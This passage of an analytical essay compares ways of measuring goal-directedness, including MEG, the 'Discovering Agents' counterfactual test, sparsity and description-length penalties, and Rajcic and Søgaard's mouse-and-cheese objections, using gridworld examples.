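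If any difference between two outcomes is enough to count them as distinct, though, nobody's preferences are ever inconsistent. Broome treats two outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. This would let a researcher add "has broken a promise" to a state description, but probably not "has just switched cells". The rule is principled, and it doesn't refer to the behaviour the researcher wants to explain. But someone has to judge what it is rational to care about, which is hard to do for Maurice and much harder for a program in a gridworld.

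If agency depends on a reference frame, as Abel and colleagues argue, any judgment about whether a system is an agent can change when the system is described differently. They use Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick to show that even a system's boundary is a choice, since we can count the stick as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Whether a system adapts is also a choice. A policy with one fixed action per state is adaptive if any change of action counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in the rule for selecting actions counts. Attributing goals requires a choice too, since one could say that even a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

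Abel and colleagues' argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of a reference frame to later work. Even if they are right, requiring a verdict to hold under every redescription would be too strict to be useful, since all five restrictions would fail. It is more reasonable to require that it hold under the descriptions someone had a reason to use before seeing the behaviour. In the two-cell world, nobody had a reason to include the last move in the description, because it doesn't affect what happens next. Abel and colleagues make a related suggestion, to choose a frame by how well it helps us predict or explain the system.

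### Choosing before looking

Choosing the target variables in advance has the simplest justification of the four restrictions. People attributed a desire to Dennett's lectern only after they knew it would stay put, so the attribution didn't help them predict that. Similarly, if a researcher adds "distance from the left wall" to the list of target variables after watching a mouse go left, the resulting high score is no evidence of a goal.

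A list chosen in advance can still be a bad one. If it includes both the system's situation and its move, every deterministic policy gets the top score. The formula may also contain arbitrary choices. Adam Shimi's *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness* proposes several numbers for describing how a system relates to a goal. One measures how badly the goal explains the system's actions. At each step, it takes the value lost by not choosing the best action, as a fraction of the best action's value.

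A commenter objected that this number can change when the goal doesn't. If the best action is worth 10 and the system's action is worth 8, the error is 20%. Adding 100 to the value of every action changes no preferences, but it reduces the error to 2/110, or under 2%. The commenter's broader complaint was that if several formulas seem equally plausible, the one we pick is only a proxy for the idea. Shimi eventually agreed.

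MEG does better on this point because shifting or rescaling the utility function doesn't change its score. MacDermott and colleagues wanted this property because utility functions usually have no natural zero or unit. That reason doesn't depend on examples such as mice or pendulums.

### The rock in the pipe

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use this example to argue that we need to know what a system would do if things were different. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

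Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. By going right it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and by going left with probability 0.3. A mouse that wants the cheese goes right, and so does a mouse that always goes right. Now suppose we move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and give both mice time to learn this. The first mouse will start going left and the second won't. We could also make the ice so slippery that a mouse usually slides the wrong way. A mouse that wanted the cheese on the right would then learn to set off to the left.

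Kenton and colleagues also require the goal to predict a change in the policy. Correctly predicting new behaviour isn't enough, because the copying reward for "always switch" still predicts what the pendulum does after someone swaps the buttons.

The two-cell world shows how much this adds. The buttons in each cell can be normal or swapped, which gives four layouts. Suppose the system can see the layout and may follow any of the four policies in each. There are then 4⁴ = 256 ways for it to respond:

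| Allowed goals | Responses that are uniquely optimal in every layout |
|---|---|
| Being in one particular cell | 2 of 256 |
| Copying rewards that name a button for each cell | 4 of 256 |
| Copying rewards that may also mention the layout | 256 of 256 |

State-based goals allowed half of the policies with a single layout, but with several they allow less than 1% of the responses. The four responses in the second row belong to systems that press the same buttons in every layout. The last row shows that the check is useless if the reward may change with the environment, so the researcher has to require one goal for all the layouts.

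This approach also has drawbacks. If we changed a heater so that it cooled the room, an ordinary thermostat would behave as before, so Kenton and colleagues say that it isn't an agent. For the same reason, most trained policies aren't agents once training has stopped. They reply that the thermostat together with its designers is an agent, and so is the training process, because the designers or the training would have produced something different for a different world. That seems a reasonable explanation of where a thermostat's purpose comes from, but it doesn't help someone who has only the finished policy.

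MacDermott and colleagues also point out that the method depends on which variables a researcher labels as "mechanisms", the variables that set how the world works. The same causal model can contain an agent when these labels are included and no agent when they are left out. So the definition that does best on new behaviour can give different results when the same system is described differently.

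Shimi's post describes another check, the "generalization factor". A goal here is a list of states to reach in each of many environments. For every starting point from which the goal is reachable, the system gets 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't. The factor is the average of these results minus a correction for how trivial the goal is. Without the correction, any system would get the maximum score for the goal of being in any state at all.

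The correction depends on how many steps a system that moves at random would need to have, for example, a 90% chance of reaching the goal. Its chance of ever reaching the goal wouldn't be useful, because in a small world it nearly always gets there eventually. In the two-cell world, a system that starts in B and tosses a coin for each move has a 94% chance of having reached A by the fourth step. It would need thousands of steps to get from one end of a hundred-cell corridor to the other. Shimi doesn't settle what percentage to use. Shimi also requires the goal to have a shorter description than the system, which rules out the goal of ending up wherever the system ends up.

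Arghal and colleagues ran a modest version of this check on GPT-OSS-20B. They reflected, rotated and transposed their grids, and separately swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the model's performance. A fixed rule such as "go up, and at the top go right" would have failed on many of the altered grids, so the goal square predicts the model's behaviour better than such a rule does. This is good evidence against a memorised route, but it doesn't exclude a general routine for reaching marked squares.

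*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes another protocol, FIT-Eval, which Chiappetta and Mahari based on American case law and philosophical writing about intent. Part of it grades whether an AI system keeps to its goal when the situation is ambiguous or someone tries to redirect it. A system at level 0 only reacts. At level 1 it can restate a goal but is easy to redirect, and at level 2 it keeps the goal within a single context or for a short time. We would want to find a lasting goal, but persistence alone isn't enough to show one, since a pendulum's motion also doesn't change when someone tries to redirect it with words.

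One might also require the beliefs we ascribe to a system to change sensibly as it learns. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) proves that this requirement excludes nothing if the system has no cognitive limits. The paper ascribes to a system a set of beliefs and the goal of making some event happen at least once. Any deterministic policy is the only optimal one for a system that believes deviating from it would permanently remove all chance of success, much as with Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior.

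That ascription remains available after every new observation. McGregor and colleagues show that if a policy is optimal for some beliefs and goal, the rest of the policy is optimal for the updated beliefs. The update follows Bayes' theorem, with the added assumption that the system hasn't succeeded yet, because its actions don't matter if it has. With limited memory, the requirement can exclude some policies, but in their example it excludes the absent-minded driver's coin-tossing, which is the best policy available.

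McGregor and colleagues call their result a kind of "no-go theorem" for identifying agents by their behaviour. They admit that their framework doesn't provide a way to rank ascriptions, and they suspect that doing so depends on limits on what a system can compute. Their theorem leaves out the system's real environment. A researcher who fixes the environment, as in a gridworld, has already ruled out the belief that any departure from the system's actual behaviour is fatal.

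### The restrictions compared

| Restriction | Exclusion | Redescription | Advance choice | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-based rewards | Partly: in the ten-cell world they exclude nearly everything if a policy must be uniquely optimal, but only 0.04% if ties count. | No: adding the last move to the state readmits all four policies in the two-cell world. | Yes, if nobody adds to the state description after seeing the behaviour. | Often: wanting to be in A implies a definite move even after someone swaps the buttons. |
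| Target variables fixed in advance | It depends on the list: the cheese alone excludes the mouse that always goes left, but position and move together exclude no deterministic mouse. | No: recording which cheese the mouse gets can raise its score from 0 to 0.69. | Yes: the restriction consists of choosing in advance. | Not by itself: MEG covers only the situations that the system meets. |
| Sparse rewards | No: a reward on a single transition can make any of the four two-cell policies optimal. | No: dividing the rewarded cell into ten smaller ones turns one reward into ten. | Partly: a researcher can fix the number of rewards, but has little reason to prefer 1% of states to 10%. | Unknown: Xu and Rivera's classifiers give a score but no goal from which to predict anything. |
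| Comparison with a goal-free explanation | Yes with four balloons, but not if every copying reward is on the list. | No: letting devices respond to their position more than doubles their loss on the ten steps to the right. | Yes: both groups of hypotheses have their weights before the first move. | Partly: each move tests a prediction based on the earlier ones, but always on the same map. |
| Penalty on complicated rewards | Yes for policies written as lists, since few of them have a much shorter description. | Only in large worlds: on a small floor, a change of language can outweigh the whole saving. | Yes, if the researcher chooses the language first. | Often: "the top right corner" applies to a new maze, and a list of moves for the old one doesn't. |

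Sparsity is the worst of these restrictions and has the weakest justification. Xu and Rivera wanted it as a rough measure of simplicity, so penalising description length directly makes more sense. State-based rewards are better justified when the concern is systems that steer towards some future state of the world, because the restriction then follows from that concern.

Most of the entries for advance choice are favourable, partly because a researcher can simply promise not to change a list. It is much harder to arrange for a goal to predict new behaviour, because that depends on the system, so the last column seems the most important. The goals that do well there are mostly about places or outcomes and fit in a few words. This is an independent reason to prefer state-based rewards and short descriptions, at least in worlds where someone can check that such goals carry over.

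### Three mice and a stone

Rajcic and Søgaard would say that no combination of these restrictions makes the measurement objective. They support this partly with variations on the mouse-and-cheese example, which they direct at MEG and similar measures. All but one of these variations cause MEG less trouble than Rajcic and Søgaard suggest.

In the first variation there is no cheese, so every policy is equally good at getting it. Rajcic and Søgaard object that wandering about then looks the same as pursuing cheese. MEG gives every mouse a score of 0 here, as it does with any constant reward, though every mouse would count as goal-directed under a definition that included any optimal policy.

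Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge the zero in a footnote, but reply that it is also the highest score available in that grid, so all behaviours are equally directed towards the cheese. That is true, but they all score at the bottom of the scale, even though an empty grid gives no evidence about whether a mouse likes cheese. If the cheese is present in half of the trials, a mouse that goes to it whenever it can, and otherwise tosses a coin, scores half of 0.69, or 0.35.

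The second variation replaces the mouse with a stone. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that MEG may already deal with this, because MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system can't be goal-directed towards something it doesn't affect. If the model gives the stone only one option, its score is log 1 = 0. But suppose a researcher keeps the mouse's diagram and lists three options (left, right and stay). The stone always stays, so it never gets the cheese. A system that disliked cheese would either stay or move away, so staying has a probability of 1/2 under that hypothesis, compared with 1/3 under random guessing. The stone therefore scores log 3 − log 2 = 0.41 for avoiding cheese.

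The stone is a problem for MEG if the list of options includes things the system can't do, because the definition takes that list as given. Kenton and colleagues' check would expose the mistake. If we arranged for the cheese to roll towards anything that stayed still, a cheese-avoider would learn to move, while the stone would stay still.

In the third variation, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that the result depends on how we formalise the choice and on what "affecting" the utility means. If the target is whether the mouse ends up in the hole, the result depends on neither. All policies again have the same expected utility, so every mouse scores 0, whether or not we draw an arrow from the move to the outcome. If the target also includes the side from which the mouse falls in, a mouse that always goes left scores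 0.69. Rajcic and Søgaard are therefore right that the result depends on the researcher, but only through the same choice of target variables as before.

Their stronger objection concerns how finely to describe a goal. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, or would any cheese do? Would it still come if it could eat the cheese only later? In general, they ask how to distinguish a goal with a given list of conditions from the same goal with one more condition.

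MEG can answer this for any condition that varies. Take three equally common kinds of trial: cheddar on one side and nothing on the other, brie and nothing, and cheddar and brie. One mouse wants any cheese and another wants only cheddar, and each tosses a coin when it doesn't care. Their scores are:

| Mouse | Goal tested: any cheese | Goal tested: cheddar only |
|---|---|---|
| Wants any cheese | 0.46 | 0.09 |
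| Wants only cheddar | 0.09 | 0.46 |

If the grid had contained only cheddar, the two goals would have predicted the same behaviour, and no score could have distinguished them. The experiment settles the question about cheddar but not whether the mouse cares about the brand. Some condition always remains untested, so Rajcic and Søgaard are right that behaviour never determines a goal in full detail. It can still rule out particular alternatives, often the ones people are worried about.

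Two mice that react to each other pose a further problem. The best move for each may depend on the other's policy, and some researchers argue that the calculations soon become intractable. A researcher can hold one mouse's policy fixed and treat that mouse as part of the environment, but the score then applies only to meetings with that opponent. Most gridworlds in this literature contain a single system, so the problem hasn't come up much yet.

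Rajcic and Søgaard also don't think that looking inside a system would settle the matter. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This suggests that goals are hard to read from raw weights, but it is only weak evidence about methods that study what a network computes as it runs.

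### Relative to what?

Rajcic and Søgaard are open to keeping the measures as useful tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings. MEG scores are only relative anyway, since MacDermott and colleagues treat them as evidence from a chosen set of variables. A score of 0.69 for the cheese means that wanting or avoiding cheese predicts the mouse's moves perfectly in that grid, and anyone who accepts the diagram can check this.

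Goal-directedness can be measured relative to a list of target variables, just as speed can be measured relative to a train or a track. But physics has a rule for converting between the two speeds, and researchers have no such rule for converting scores between lists. They know only a few inequalities. For example, a more detailed list can't lower the best score. Until someone finds more of these relations, two researchers using different lists can each have a correct score and still be unable to say whose system is more goal-directed.
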